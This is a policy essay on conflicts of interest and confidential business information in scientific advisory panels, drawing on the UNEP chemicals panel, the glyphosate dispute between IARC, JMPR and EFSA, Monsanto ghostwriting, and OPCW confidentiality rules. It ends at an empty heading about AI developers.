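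UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), the secretariat's first draft for the chemicals panel, does not ban industry employees. It closely follows the IPCC's policy. A company toxicologist could become an author after declaring her job and any interests of her employer that might seem to influence her judgment. A committee would then decide whether she had a conflict and whether she could resolve it, perhaps by recusing herself from part of the work. The draft also keeps the IPCC's exception for authors who make a unique contribution, but this exception does not cover the Bureau, the panel's elected leadership.

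The draft changes the IPCC's wording in a way that matters a great deal for employees. Its passage separating conflicts from strong opinions refers to direct and material gain by "an individual, or an organization", so an employer's profit could create a conflict even if the toxicologist's salary stayed the same. The draft disclosure form, however, first covers interests that could bring the expert herself such a gain, and only later covers her employer's interests. She would have to disclose her employer's relevant interests either way, but two committees could read the same text and disagree about whether she has a conflict.

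The proposed committee would have six Bureau members, six members of the panel's scientific committee and two lawyers. An expert who disagreed with its decision could ask the Bureau for a review. Governments have since begun to elect the Bureau, which appears to have ten seats, so most of the people reviewing the decision might already have helped make it.

Governments then negotiated the text. In June 2024, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that the text still had many brackets, which mark unsettled wording. Its *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024) says that delegates had discussed whether to refer to the WHO's procedures. UNEP's *Scenario note for the resumed third session* (2025) explains that the following year delegates would concentrate on the panel's founding document and rules of procedure, and pass the policy on unchanged. On 20 June 2025, governments established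 the panel and forwarded the draft policy to its first session.

The wording still in dispute appears in IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026). IPEN, which campaigns against toxic chemicals, wanted to keep a phrase extending the definition to interests from the past four years. It wanted to delete words limiting disclosure to "significant and relevant" interests, arguing that the committee should decide what is relevant. It also called for the panel to publish information on all participants' potential conflicts and the outcome of any investigation. The secretariat's 2023 text would have kept most of this confidential.

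IPEN's paper does not mention a ban on company employees, either to defend one in the draft or to request one. A group so concerned about industry influence would hardly have overlooked such a ban, so the forwarded draft probably still has reviewers judge experts one by one.

### A plenary without rules

Some 127 of the panel's member states and 232 observer organisations attended its first plenary in Geneva in February 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) describes a week of arguments about procedure. Members elected a chair and most of the Bureau, but agreed on only 12 of the 50 draft rules of procedure at second reading. They did not adopt an agenda, set up a trust fund or fix a date for the next session.

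One obstacle was a contested Eastern European place on the Bureau. Russia opposed any vote its nominee might lose, so it would not let members borrow the Environment Assembly's rules, which allow voting. Other countries also insisted that the panel needed its own rules first. The Bulletin's account of the week records no negotiation on the conflict-of-interest policy. IPEN's *Science-Policy Panel Talks Close, with Little Talk of Science or Policy* (2026) complained that some countries had been able to block progress, and repeated the group's call for strong rules on conflicts.

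The dispute over industry experts therefore did not cause the plenary to fail, at least not directly. The Bulletin left open whether the cause was geopolitics, "entrenched economic interests" or a wish to play down the science of pollution. If economic interests were responsible, governments were the ones defending them at the plenary, so banning company employees as authors would have made no difference.

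Progress since then has been slow. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) reports that the chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez, convened delegates from 90 member states and the European Union in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October. They discussed only the rules of procedure. The United Nations (2026) invited members and the European Union, but not observer organisations, to nominate up to two experts each.

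The interim secretariat published the resulting documents on 11 November and scheduled an online briefing for 14 December to help members prepare for the resumed first session. The panel still had no work programme in November, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (2026). The conflict-of-interest policy is still a draft, and governments appear not to have negotiated its text since June 2024.

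### Between a seat and a ban

A panel can exclude company employees as authors and still use them in other ways, or it can admit them as authors but bar them from work on substances their employers make or compete with.

| Role | What the panel gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Information the company chooses to offer | The company may leave out what hurts it |
| Witness | Answers to the panel's own questions | Members may not know what to ask |
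| Reviewer without a vote | Corrections to a draft | Companies can send more comments than volunteers can handle |
| Author barred from the employer's substances | Full participation on other topics | Assumptions in one chapter can affect another |

Industry experts on chemicals are probably most useful as reviewers. A company toxicologist can point out that a draft has misread a study or missed a use of the chemical, and the panel's authors decide whether she is right. If the panel publishes her comments and their replies, outsiders can check whether her comments changed the text and why. Limiting the length of comments, or asking reviewers to rank them by importance, would make it harder for a company to overwhelm the authors.

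Reviewers can have conflicts too. The secretariat's draft applies to authors and review editors, among others, but not to ordinary reviewers. IPEN wants conflict-of-interest provisions at the review stage. It also proposes a separate procedure for reviewing information from industry, so even this critic of the industry expects the panel to use companies' information.

The observer's role is not secure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) lists non-governmental participation among the most contentious subjects when governments created the panel. In Geneva, a couple of members wanted states to have a say in approving observers, and one suggestion was to require the agreement of two-thirds of the members before an observer could speak. Such a rule would silence campaign groups as readily as trade associations. Combined with a ban on industry authors, it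 would also leave companies few ways to correct a mistake in public.

### Does exclusion cost knowledge?

The ozone technology panel managed without CFC manufacturers at first because it included companies that bought CFCs from them. This was a single case and lasted only a year or two, but it suggests that a panel loses little by excluding one kind of company if another kind knows nearly as much and has different interests. A ban on everyone who makes, sells or uses a chemical would exclude both kinds.

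How much a ban would harm a panel's work also depends on what the panel needs to know. For a report on whether a chemical is toxic, a company's most valuable contribution is test data, which it can give to independent toxicologists without joining the panel. A panel reporting on whether factories can do without the chemical needs engineers who have tried. The chemicals panel's functions include assessing current issues and looking ahead for new ones, and governments also want it to identify policy options. A ban would probably do little harm to its work on hazards but rather more to its work on substitutes.

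The toxicity argument depends on companies handing over their data. Tobacco regulators can use disclosure laws to compel this, but a panel of scientists must ask governments to use their powers. Where no law requires disclosure, companies may be less willing to help a panel that has excluded them. However, they may be just as selective if the panel admits them, since a seat gives a company influence over the report whether or not it shares its data.

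In the model of biased advice, a fairly accurate outsider could be a better adviser than a biased insider. A panel can find outsiders that good for many questions about hazard, but it will struggle to find them for a new inhaler propellant that only a few companies have tested. In that case, it could bar each company's employees from drafting text or making decisions about their own product and its rivals, but still question them about their trials. Engineers from companies with no stake in inhalers could help to judge the answers.

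## Independence of the evidence

A panel that excludes company employees can still judge a product by tests the company paid for. Pesticide makers have to show regulators that their products are safe, so they commission most of the animal studies. In the dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, critics have faulted both the panel members' ties and the evidence, but the influence of either is hard to separate from ordinary disagreement about method.

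In March 2015, the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". *WHO FAO committee JMPR re-assesses glyphosate*, a statement from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), explains that a task force then recommended a new review by JMPR, the expert meeting that proposes residue limits for food. In May 2016, JMPR concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet". The WHO denied any contradiction and called the two findings "different, yet complementary", according to The Western Producer's *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert*.

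### Can it cause cancer, and does it in food?

A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, while the risk it poses also depends on how much of it reaches people. IARC judges only the hazard. WHO (2016) explained that classifying a hazard is the first step in a risk assessment, which then considers doses and how people are exposed.

*Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) found no cancer effect in rats but could not exclude one in mice at very high doses. People eat far less glyphosate than those mice did, so JMPR could consider a cancer risk from food unlikely without ruling out that glyphosate can cause cancer.

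The two bodies also considered different exposures. IARC looked at people who work with glyphosate as well as those who eat traces of it, and it assessed glyphosate together with the commercial products that contain it, which may include more toxic ingredients. JMPR's conclusion covers only exposure through food, so it doesn't apply to farmworkers who get the spray on their skin.

These two differences explain how both official statements can be true, but they don't explain the whole dispute. Seven months after IARC's review, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) considered much the same question and reached the opposite conclusion, finding glyphosate unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*, report that a workshop on such disputes did not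 consider hazard versus risk a main reason for the split. However, the workshop compared IARC with European and American regulators, not with JMPR.

IARC's approach also does not make it consistently stricter. Tarazona and colleagues compared its classifications of 53 pesticides with the European Union's. By their counts, which add up to 54 rather than 53, the two were equivalent for 29 pesticides, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11.

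### Company studies on both sides

According to Tarazona and colleagues, only one published study had tested glyphosate itself for cancer in rats, and it found no significant increase in tumours. IARC and EFSA therefore both relied mainly on company-sponsored animal studies. The common description of the dispute as independent science against industry science is mostly wrong for this part of the evidence.

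IARC's rules let it use an unpublished company study only if a regulator has published a summary. It had seven studies: the published one and six from documents that JMPR published in 2004 and the US EPA published in 1993. EFSA read the companies' original reports and had five more studies that it considered valid, two in mice and three in rats.

The five extra studies do not prove that EFSA was right. The EU assessment lists six statistically significant upward trends in mouse tumours, four of them from the two mouse studies that IARC had not seen. A panel that interpreted tumour data as IARC did might have found the larger set of studies more worrying.

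The choice of studies mattered more for the question of whether glyphosate damages DNA. IARC found strong evidence that it does, based on published work on people, other animals and plants, including tests of commercial products. The EU assessment used laboratory tests and studies in live mammals. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a commentary critical of regulators, says they relied mostly on company tests for DNA damage, about 1 per cent of which were positive.

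By contrast, five of the 11 studies in live mammals that IARC reported were positive. Tarazona and colleagues point out that IARC left out four negative studies that JMPR had described. Including those studies would make the count five of 15, still far above 1 per cent. Tarazona and colleagues add that the positive results came from injecting large doses into the abdomen, which can damage DNA simply by poisoning cells.

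### Four mice with tumours

Most of the disagreement between IARC and EFSA was about how to read the same tumours. One company-sponsored study from 1993 found these numbers of male mice with haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels:

| Daily dose, mg per kg of body weight | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with tumours | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Suppose glyphosate had no effect and the four tumours occurred at random. A pairwise test compares only the top-dose group with the untreated mice. The chance that all four tumours would fall among the 50 treated mice is

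50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97,

or about 5.9 per cent. That is just above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the result is not statistically significant.

A trend test uses all 200 mice and asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. The chance that all four would fall in the top-dose group is

50/200 × 49/199 × 48/198 × 47/197,

or about 0.4 per cent, which is clearly significant. Both calculations ignore differences in how long the mice lived.

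IARC gave weight to the trend, but the EU assessors discounted it because the pairwise test was not significant and because untreated mice in the laboratory's earlier studies had developed such tumours at similar rates. Chartres and colleagues object that, under EPA guidelines, a significant result in either test is enough to rule out chance, and that IARC generally considers it wrong to dismiss an increase by citing earlier control groups.

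The EU assessors' argument about the number of comparisons is stronger. A study that checks 20 kinds of tumour in each sex makes 40 comparisons. In 12 such studies, one or two results as extreme as the blood-vessel tumours could occur by chance. The assessors therefore looked for the same tumour at similar doses in other studies and did not find it consistently. They also noted that several of the trends appeared only at doses above 4,000 mg per kg, over four times the recommended maximum, at which the mice were visibly ill. This objection does not apply to the study in the table, whose top dose was the recommended maximum.

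Critics reply that differences in laboratory, diet and mouse strain make raw tumour counts inconsistent even if an effect is real. Chartres and colleagues cite a later analysis that pooled the studies, adjusted for these differences and found many of the tumour results consistent.

IARC and EFSA disagreed less about the human evidence. Some studies that compared cancer patients with healthy people linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, but studies that followed groups of people over time did not confirm the link. IARC called this evidence "limited", by which it means that a causal link is credible but chance or bias could explain the findings. Most of EFSA's experts called it "very limited" and not enough for a classification.

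The classification of glyphosate therefore depended mostly on how the animal studies were interpreted. IARC normally classifies a substance as a "probable" carcinogen when the human evidence is limited and the animal evidence is sufficient. With weaker animal evidence, it would ordinarily have classified glyphosate as only a "possible" carcinogen.

Nobody can put percentages on these causes, but the record supports a rough ranking:

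| Difference | IARC and JMPR | IARC and EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or risk | Explains much, since JMPR left a hazard in mice open | Explains little, since both judged the hazard |
| All exposures or diet | Explains much, since JMPR did not judge farm work | Explains little |
| Choice of studies | Explains some, mainly on DNA damage | Explains some, mainly on DNA damage |
| Weighing of the data | Explains some | Explains most |

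Both detailed accounts come from people involved in the dispute. Tarazona and his colleagues worked for EFSA and the German institute that had drafted the EU assessment. Christopher Portier, one of Chartres's co-authors, had taken part in IARC's meeting.

### Who may sit, and what they may read

IARC is stricter than JMPR about both members and evidence. It allows only experts it considers free of conflicts of interest to carry out the evaluation. It may also include "invited specialists", who have valuable knowledge but a real or apparent conflict. They can join the discussion, but they may not chair it, draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

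JMPR's guidance appears in a critical paper by Bauer-Panskus (2016), in *The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) and the review of glyphosate*, written for the campaign group Testbiotech. The guidance tells the WHO's secretary for the meeting to ask whether anyone drafting a review has a conflict over a particular compound. It gives three examples:

- the drafter has worked for the company sponsoring the compound, or has an interest in it;
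- she carried out some of the studies under review; or
- she was recently closely involved in evaluating the compound for a national or other international body.

The last example is stricter than the rules of many panels, and it matters for pesticides because the same regulators take part in reviews at several levels. According to Bauer-Panskus, staff of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had helped with the EU's review of glyphosate and with earlier JMPR reviews of it. BfR says it took no part in the May 2016 JMPR meeting.

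None of the examples clearly covers a post at an institute that many companies fund. JMPR reported that all its experts had completed declaration forms for its 2015 meeting and that it had identified no conflicts.

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) works from unpublished reports that companies submit, as do European regulators. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, a review critical of them, quotes the European Chemicals Agency as saying that EU law "requires us to work with unpublished studies undertaken or commissioned by industry". The law makes the company that will profit from a pesticide pay for testing it, which seems fair. It also requires laboratories to follow "good laboratory practice", a system of record-keeping and inspection that makes results easier to trace and harder to invent. But a well-documented study can still address the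 wrong question or use too few animals.

IARC's rule lets outsiders check more of the evidence it relied on, but it excludes valid unpublished results that no regulator has summarised. JMPR considers more evidence, but outsiders have to trust its reading of reports that companies may keep secret.

### Ties on both sides

The day after JMPR published its conclusion, Neslen (2016) reported in the *Guardian* article *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk* that JMPR's chair, Alan Boobis, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a company-funded research organisation. Angelo Moretto, who was co-chair according to Neslen but rapporteur according to Bauer-Panskus, sat on the board of an ILSI institute for health and environmental sciences.

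In 2012, ILSI took $500,000 from Monsanto, which made Roundup, and $528,500 from CropLife International, a trade group that represents Monsanto and other pesticide makers. Greenpeace put total contributions to ILSI that year at $2.4 million, based on what appeared to be a list of ILSI's major donors. If that figure is right, the two donations made up over 40 per cent of it.

The money went to the institute, and neither report says that Boobis or Moretto received any of it. Boobis was not able to comment to Neslen, and ILSI's Washington office did not immediately respond. In response to Testbiotech's separate claims about tobacco, Boobis said that he had attended one meeting organised by British American Tobacco, had taken no payment or travel expenses and had declined to attend more. Testbiotech then withdrew its claim that he had joined the company's group.

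Other bodies had already decided that ILSI posts were a problem. According to Greenpeace, the WHO reportedly barred ILSI in 2006 from activities that set chemical standards for food and water, and EFSA stopped letting its panel members work with ILSI. JMPR's work leads to such standards. Barring an organisation does not automatically bar its officers, but the WHO should at least have explained why its reason for barring ILSI did not apply to ILSI's officers.

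IARC's critics focus on Portier, an American statistician. He attended its 2015 meeting as an invited specialist while working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Afterwards, lawyers for people suing Monsanto hired him as a consultant, and he testified for their clients as an expert witness.

In his defence, IARC knew about the advocacy post, and his role kept him from drafting the text on cancer data or taking part in the evaluation. His paid legal work came after the meeting, so it could have influenced the vote only if he had expected it and had swayed colleagues who voted. His later contracts are not evidence of either, but they are a good reason to read his later criticism of EFSA with the same caution as a consultant's defence of Monsanto.

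Boobis led the meeting that reached JMPR's conclusion, while Portier could only take part in IARC's discussion. But Portier later earned money personally from the dispute, and the reports about Boobis show no such payment.

### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". The authors worked for a medical college, a university and a consultancy. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" but named none of them as an author.

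In 2017, a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it. The outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and the employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review of glyphosate's safety the same way.

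The journal did nothing until Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes asked it to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its editors, said that nobody had complained to him before. He retracted the review that November. His notice, which Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, quotes at length, gives these reasons among others:

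- Monsanto employees may have helped write the review without credit.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors, and they had not disclosed this.
- The conclusions on cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although others existed.

The editor did not find that anyone had invented data. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, told Retraction Watch that the acknowledgments had described its involvement appropriately. In 2017, Williams's college found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against putting his name on a ghostwritten paper.

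In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 co-authors want the journal to reverse its retraction of the glyphosate review. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have shared them, and that the review disclosed this gap. They add that later reviewers saw those studies and reached similar conclusions. Ten of the 66, including Borgert, declared recent jobs, consulting or legal and regulatory work connected with glyphosate.

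Their point about the missing studies is a reasonable defence of the authors, but it does not answer the charge of ghostwriting. Some of their supporting evidence is also less independent than it sounds. They cite a 2016 review by "four independent expert panels", with Williams as its first author, and note in their reference list that it was corrected in 2018. Retraction Watch reports that three glyphosate papers with Williams as an author were corrected that year because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement.

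Ghostwriting defeats disclosure, because a panel cannot allow for a tie that a paper conceals. It also lets a company cite its own work as outside support. In *Glyphosate Results Revisited*, Farmer, Lash and Acquavella (2005) criticised a study of American pesticide users for neglecting the 2000 review's conclusions on DNA damage. Farmer worked for Monsanto, and Acquavella had retired from it. In a reply with the same title, De Roos, Svec and colleagues (2005) were puzzled by the criticism, since their study had found no link between glyphosate and cancer overall, only a possible link with multiple myeloma that needed further study.

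The review probably had more effect on public debate and general guidance than on the main regulatory decisions. Science Media Centre New Zealand's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* notes that a New Zealand guideline for health officers still cited it in 2024. According to Borgert and colleagues, EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and the large agencies and JMPR judge the underlying studies rather than rely on reviews of them. Moretto and Boobis made the same case for JMPR's conclusion in a 2026 paper.

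Newer European assessments have not moved closer to IARC's. ECHA proposed no change to glyphosate's classification in 2022, and according to Borgert and colleagues, EFSA's 2023 review again reached conclusions similar to those of the retracted paper. A US federal appeals court rejected the EPA's earlier cancer finding in 2022. The EPA said in December 2025 that it would publish a new assessment for comment in 2026 and would not rely on the retracted review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

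### Method or ties?

EFSA, which had excluded people with ILSI posts, was less worried than JMPR about the mouse tumours. If those posts had determined JMPR's answer, EFSA should have been harder on glyphosate than JMPR was. JMPR also reached the same conclusion about the dietary risk from glyphosate, malathion and diazinon, all of which IARC had just classified as probable carcinogens. Both facts suggest that method mattered more than the chair's post. They are not conclusive, because Greenpeace reported that most of the scientists involved in EFSA's assessment refused to be named, so outsiders could not check them for other ties.

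Documents can provide more direct proof. Bauer-Panskus describes how the tobacco industry secretly paid a toxicologist, Gaston Vettorazzi, in the 1990s to keep JMPR from declaring a tobacco fungicide carcinogenic. Researchers learned of this from the industry's files, which also show that it was satisfied with his work. Nobody has produced similar documents about JMPR's 2016 meeting. Drafts would be strong evidence if they showed that a member with industry ties had removed a finding over colleagues' objections and without a scientific reason.

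Another sign would be that a panel departed from its rules only when doing so helped a company. Critics make this complaint about the EPA's handling of trend tests. To support it, they would have to show that the agency accepted a significant trend by itself as evidence for other chemicals but rejected it for glyphosate.

Researchers could also give toxicologists with and without industry ties the same tumour tables, with the names of the chemical and its maker removed. If the two groups disagreed about the unnamed chemical, their training or general outlook would be the likely cause. If they disagreed only after learning that it was glyphosate, loyalty or hostility to its makers would be a more plausible cause.

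None of these checks would reveal a fault in the studies themselves, because the fault would mislead every panel that read them. Suppose each of three panels has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging sound evidence, independently of the others. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the shared studies would mislead every panel, the chance that all three are wrong rises to almost 11 per cent. Adding more panels would barely reduce it. Agreement among EFSA, ECHA and JMPR is therefore weaker support than three independent verdicts would be. The same would be true of agreement among AI panels that all relied on the same developer's tests.

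To reduce the risk of bias, a panel needs some evidence that industry did not control. Companies could still pay for the tests through a fund, with a regulator choosing the laboratory and approving the design. If a panel cannot arrange this, it could ask for an independent repeat of the one or two studies that its conclusion depends on most. It could also require a signed statement of who drafted and paid for each review it cites, which would cost almost nothing.

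## Confidential business information

Confidential business information is information a firm keeps secret because rivals could profit from it. Under a similar test for trade secrets in EU law, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). Pesticide makers let regulators read animal studies that they do not publish, but a treaty panel may need facts that firms guard even more closely, such as what a substitute costs to make or why a trial of it failed.

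Such information causes three separate problems for a panel:

- A firm may refuse to hand over anything a rival might see.
- A panel member may carry a firm's secrets home to her own employer.
- Outsiders cannot check conclusions that the panel drew from secret data.

Measures that reassure a firm its data will stay confidential, such as locking the data in a safe, can leave everyone else with less to check.

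A firm's reluctance to share information can affect a whole treaty. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. When they wrote, the convention still had no formal inspection process.

### Secrets on the ozone panel

TEAP's rules on confidential information deal mostly with members' own interests. Under the terms of reference published by the Ozone Secretariat, a member may decline to declare an interest if doing so would materially harm commercial confidentiality or her ability to assign future intellectual property rights. She must state that she is withholding something and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

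Suppose an engineer on the medical and chemicals committee has a contract to test a propellant that her client has not announced. Naming the client would alert its rivals, so she may leave the contract off her disclosure form, but she then cannot take part in the committee's work on propellants. This is stricter than some grades of recusal, which makes sense because her colleagues cannot correct for an interest they don't know about.

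The phrase "related topics" is the weak point, because only the engineer knows what the hidden interest relates to. If she says it concerns propellants, she reveals part of the secret, and if she doesn't, the co-chairs have to trust her to leave the room at the right time.

The rules offer much less protection to a firm that might give TEAP its own data. Only members and people they designate may see drafts and other working papers, which keeps the papers from the public but not from competitors. If one of the inhaler makers with staff on the medical and chemicals committee submitted its production costs, it would be showing them to its rivals.

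The ban on exploiting unpublished information gives a firm little protection when a rival's engineer reads its data, because she can't forget what she has read. If she learns that the firm's new valve failed, she may well advise against a similar valve when her own company proposes one, and nobody could prove why. The heaviest penalty in the rules is dismissal, which doesn't help the firm whose secret she used.

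The opt-out also does not require anyone to share evidence. A chemist who has declared her job can sit through a discussion of a substitute without mentioning that her company tried and abandoned it.

### When safety data cannot be secret

Article 9(5) of the Stockholm Convention states that information on the health and safety of humans and the environment is not confidential. The Convention's *Draft code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2008) applies this rule to the treaty's review committee. It also bars anyone from labelling information confidential if it is already public or if firms could not keep it secret under the law of the country it comes from.

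The Rotterdam Convention has a similar rule, according to *A Consolidated Guide to the Chemical Codes and Conventions*, a campaign group's handbook. A British law on trade in hazardous chemicals, *Article 20 Exchange of information*, lists safety data sheets and a chemical's production and expiry dates among the information that is never confidential.

Outsiders can therefore check the evidence that a chemical is dangerous, but not necessarily the evidence on the cost of replacing it. A government or observer that submits cost figures to the Stockholm committee can ask for them to be kept confidential, but must give its reasons. The secretariat or the committee's chair then discusses the request with the submitter. If they cannot agree, the submitter may withdraw the information, which gives a trade association a strong bargaining position when the committee has no other source.

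If they do agree, the secretariat locks up the papers, logs who takes them out and normally stores no electronic copy. After signing a promise not to disclose the contents, committee members can read the papers in a closed session or alone, under staff supervision, at the secretariat's offices. Members may not send the papers to outside experts, so they must rely on their own expertise.

The committee may base a conclusion on confidential documents, but its reports may not reveal their contents. Where practicable, the submitter supplies a version reworded to leave out the confidential information. At the end of the review, the secretariat returns or destroys the originals. This protects the firm, but it also means the secretariat cannot re-examine the originals if the conclusion turns out to be wrong.

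In pesticide reviews, JMPR reads companies' full reports and publishes its own account of them. Companies have a commercial reason to keep even safety studies confidential, because a rival with the full report might use it to seek approval for a copy of the product. A published account gives rivals much less, but can still be detailed enough for outsiders to disagree with, as IARC did over the glyphosate tumours. This method depends on the quality of the regulator's summary.

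### Inspectors in chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter commercial plants and may see production methods unrelated to weapons. The treaty therefore includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The OPCW's policy for applying the annex (OPCW, 2018) is more than 60 pages long and sorts confidential information into three levels.

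| Level | Effect of a leak on a state, a firm or the treaty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, less sensitive cost data |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Process flow diagrams, samples, lists of customers and what each one bought |

The state that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level, so a firm has to work through its government. A state may not use secrecy to hide a breach of the treaty. The annex limits staff to the documents they need for their work. Inspectors can often read the most sensitive papers at the plant without removing them.

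Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires. If they come across an unrelated secret, they may not record it. Dust can carry information about a process, so the procedures include cleaning equipment and changing clothes before leaving an area. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but the annex's ban on disclosure has no end date.

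The OPCW's Director-General must investigate a suspected leak if there are enough signs of one or if a state alleges one. If the first review finds a case to answer, the Director-General can cut off a suspect's access to information or, in serious cases, suspend them. The final report comes in two versions, a full one for those involved and an edited one that any state can request. An employee who broke the rules faces disciplinary action, and a former employee can lose financial benefits. In the worst cases, the Director-General can waive their legal immunity so that national courts can act. A commission of 20 people who hold no other OPCW office handles disputes between a state and the organisation, first by mediation. If mediation fails, the commission can only recommend a solution.

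These remedies protect firms less than they appear to. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, and a firm that suspects a leak must either persuade its government to complain or give the Director-General enough evidence to act.

The system's main strength is that inspectors work for the OPCW. TEAP could copy the secrecy agreements, but its engineers would still go back to competing companies after each meeting. Such an agreement is much easier to keep and enforce when the signer doesn't work for a rival.

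### Working methods

Panels can borrow several methods from these bodies and combine them.

| Method | Makes firms readier to share? | Stops members carrying secrets home? | Lets outsiders check the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the secretariat sees the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| The panel sees only totals or averages | Yes, if many firms contribute | Mostly, if many firms contribute | Only the final figure |
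| Members read the data in a supervised room | Somewhat | They can't copy, but can remember | No |
| An independent auditor checks the work | Yes, if only the auditor sees the data | Yes, on the same condition | Indirectly, if they trust the auditor |
| The panel publishes a summary with reasons | No | No | Partly |

If only the secretariat sees the data, its staff need the skill to judge them. Most secretariats organise meetings and have no reason to employ technical specialists, such as an expert in inhaler valves. A panel could instead appoint an auditor with the right training and no stake in the result, such as a retired engineer, to recalculate an estimate from the firms' raw figures and publish whether it matches the panel's. The OPCW's internal auditors have the narrower job of checking whether staff follow the confidentiality rules, and a separate unit runs the confidentiality system.

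A summary with reasons takes little work and can be combined with any of the other methods. A panel that cannot publish a firm's costs can still state how many firms supplied figures, what period the figures covered, who checked them, and how much the conclusion would change if the figures were 20 per cent too high.

Secrecy also makes exaggerated claims harder to catch, and none of these methods fully solves that problem. On the early ozone panels, engineers from competing firms questioned one another's claims. Rivals are often best able to spot an exaggerated cost, but they are also the people from whom a firm most wants to hide its figures. A panel can show them the method of calculation without the figures, but they will catch fewer exaggerations that way.

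### Why an average can give secrets away

Aggregation means combining several firms' figures to hide the individual ones. It often fails when there are few firms. Suppose three producers tell a panel's secretariat what it costs them to make a substitute, and the panel publishes only the average, $7 per kilogram. Each producer can multiply the average by three, subtract its own cost and divide by two to get the average cost of the other two.

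| Producer | Its own cost, $ per kg | Mean of the other two, $ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | (21 − 4) / 2 = 8.50 |
| B | 6 | (21 − 6) / 2 = 7.50 |
| C | 11 | (21 − 11) / 2 = 5.00 |

Producer A learns that it could raise its price a good deal and still undercut at least one of its rivals. C learns that its rivals' costs are, on average, less than half its own. In general, if n firms contribute and the published average is m, a firm that submitted x can work out that the mean of the others is

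(nm − x) / (n − 1).

If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own cost to get the other's exact figure. If it covers three, a firm that already knows one rival's cost can work out the other's. For example, if the total were $21 and one company owned both A and B, with costs of $4 and $6, it would know that C's cost was $11.

Even a reader who knows none of the producers' costs can sometimes work one out from two published averages. If the average cost for A, B and C was $7, their costs added up to $21. If C then stops production and the panel publishes a new average of $5 for A and B, those two costs add up to $10. The reader can subtract to find that C's cost was $11, provided A's and B's costs have not changed.

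A firm can also report a false figure and still learn the average of the others' figures. If A reports $10 instead of $4, the panel's estimate (the average) rises by $2 to $9. A knows what it reported, so it calculates (27 − 10) / 2 and gets $8.50 as before. B and C cannot tell which figure was false because the panel published only the average.

Other simple statistics are no safer. The median of the three costs is $6, which is exactly B's cost, and publishing the range of $4 to $11 would reveal the exact costs of the lowest-cost and highest-cost producers. Rounding helps a little. If the panel publishes "about $7", meaning anything from $6.50 to $7.50, A can work out only that the mean of the other two costs is between $7.75 and $9.25.

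The usual precaution is to publish an average only when enough firms have contributed. With 20 firms, each can use the formula to work out the mean of the other 19, which reveals little about any single rival. But the substances that cause treaty panels the most trouble may have only two or three producers. For these, the panel could publish an answer to the parties' question instead of a statistic. If the parties want to know whether the substitute is affordable, it may be enough to state that no producer's cost exceeds $15, and A would learn very little about B and C from that.

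### What AI developers would keep secret

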